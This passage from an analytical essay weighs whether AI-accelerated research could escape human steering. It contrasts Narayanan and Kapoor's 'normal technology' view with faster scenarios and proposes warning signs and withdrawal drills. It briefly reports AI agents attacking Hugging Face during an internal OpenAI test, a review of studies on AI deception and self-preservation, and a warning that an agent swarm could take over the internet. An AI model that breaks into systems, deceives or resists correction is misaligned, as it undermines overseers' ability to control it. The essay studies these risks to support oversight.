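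The loop appears to be strengthening. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and by its models, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic employees estimated a 12-fold productivity gain from the newest internal model, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newest model scored fewer than five points above Mythos 5, the step from Mythos 5 to the newest model would have passed the 15% test on its own, but METR gave such employee polls little weight.

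Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of it could still hold the loop back. AI may also improve only the parts of research where results are easy to check. If two algorithms each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one of them almost free, training costs fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They estimate that the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, while Naam estimates 5 to 10 times. Neither estimate is precise enough to show how close the loop is to that point.

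Fast research is more dangerous if the models resist correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability. Many of the experiments used artificial settings, and none of the models was newer than mid-2025, so the review does not cover the attack on Hugging Face. It also leaves out cases in which people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer supervise them, which is how dependence on AI would probably develop.

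### AI as a normal technology

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, describes observers who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the fullest case for a similar view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control.

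"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and courts will adopt AI even more slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires caution. On this view, people have years to decide whether and how to use a better model.

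Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power. How much harm AI can do depends largely on what people let it control, so they expect ordinary methods such as restricted permissions, audits and fail-safes to prevent much of that harm. More and more jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

They therefore prefer resilience to restricting who may build AI. Restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies, and fail completely if one model leaks. A model writing a persuasive email also lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can filter out the fraud whichever model wrote it.

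In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until it became far more general, and that a very general AI arriving soon would not be normal. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They disagree mainly about how likely such developments are in the near future.

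Adoption data from 2026 mostly support the normal view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey suggests that institutions still rely heavily on people. Software is an exception. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

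The Hugging Face attack gives each side some evidence. Hugging Face caught the break-in before OpenAI did, and the damage was small, which supports the case for resilience. But the agents were in a test inside OpenAI, so the slow spread of AI through society offered no protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet. If so, the defences that worked in July may soon be inadequate.

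Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the wider economy much better than it fits the AI companies, which adopt their own products faster than their other customers do. Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and the company didn't have to persuade an institution such as a hospital board or a court first. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such a split, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. That would make steering harder, because voters and officials would see little sign in daily life of how fast AI was advancing inside the companies.

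### What people can undo

Whichever view is right, mistakes cost less while people can still reverse them.

| Step | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | They can't; copies remain in circulation |
| Publishing a research method | They can't, though better methods may replace it |
| Building a data centre | The owner can switch it off or use it for something else, but has already spent the money |
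| Letting skills lapse | Retraining takes years and needs someone who can still teach |
| Giving customers access to a hosted model | The company can end access within hours |
| Setting a price or tax | Days for a company, usually months for a government |
| Passing a rule | Months or years, unless the rule has an expiry date |
| Deploying AI in a service | Easy at first, harder as other systems come to rely on it |

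Deployment is the easiest of these to misjudge, because it begins as a reversible choice and can end in the kind of lock-in that Arthur described. An agency can keep the choice open by training enough staff to do the work by hand, storing its data in a format that other suppliers can read, and paying for a second system, but it has to fund these measures even in years when nothing goes wrong.

Data centres are easiest to stop before construction begins. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Communities can evidently still block part of AI's physical expansion, though a developer may build elsewhere.

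### Signs to watch

A society could pass the point of no return without any visible event to mark it. The signs below would give some warning, and together they cover all four dangers.

| What to measure | Steering is weakening if | Steering is holding if | Measured today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build a model against time to check it | Companies start the next model before the checks are done | The next model waits for the checks | Companies don't routinely publish both times |
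| Research gain per capability point | It rises above about 15% | It stays well below 15% | Rough estimates only |
| Orders obeyed | Companies evade orders or comply too late | They comply in time | Individual cases, such as the June export order |
| Pauses that held | Work restarts early or continues under another name | Outsiders confirm that it stopped | Companies announce pauses, but outsiders can rarely check |
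| Systems withdrawn after long use | Operators keep a faulty system because they can't manage without it | They withdraw it and the service continues | No systematic count |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | It falls steadily | It stays stable, or voters keep their influence as it falls | Approximately, in yearly tax statistics |
| Lead of the top developer | It grows from weeks to many months | Rivals stay close | For released models |

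Some of these signs can mislead. For example, a perfect record of obedience is weak evidence of control if regulators have given very few orders. If they have given one order and companies obeyed it, companies could still be disposed to disobey as many as 95% of orders, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten obeyed orders in a row would lower that upper limit to 26%, assuming the orders were similar and equally hard to follow.

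Companies' own figures also need outside checks. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey, and noted that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR later found that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate with any confidence how strong the loop is.

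Outsiders can find some evidence without the companies' help. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings for signs that institutions are gradually becoming dependent on AI. They also suggest monitoring network traffic to the few cloud providers that run frontier models, which would reveal more but is harder to arrange. Nobody has yet tested their framework against a confirmed loss of control.

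The most direct way to find out whether people can still withdraw an AI system is to practise withdrawing it. Banks already test their backup computers by switching to them. A hospital could run for one day each quarter without its AI, and a frontier company could halt a training run at an hour chosen by an outside evaluator. Regulators could record how long each drill took and what broke. If the hospital needed an hour to recover one year and a week the next, its managers would learn that it was becoming dependent on AI while they still had time to hire and retrain staff.
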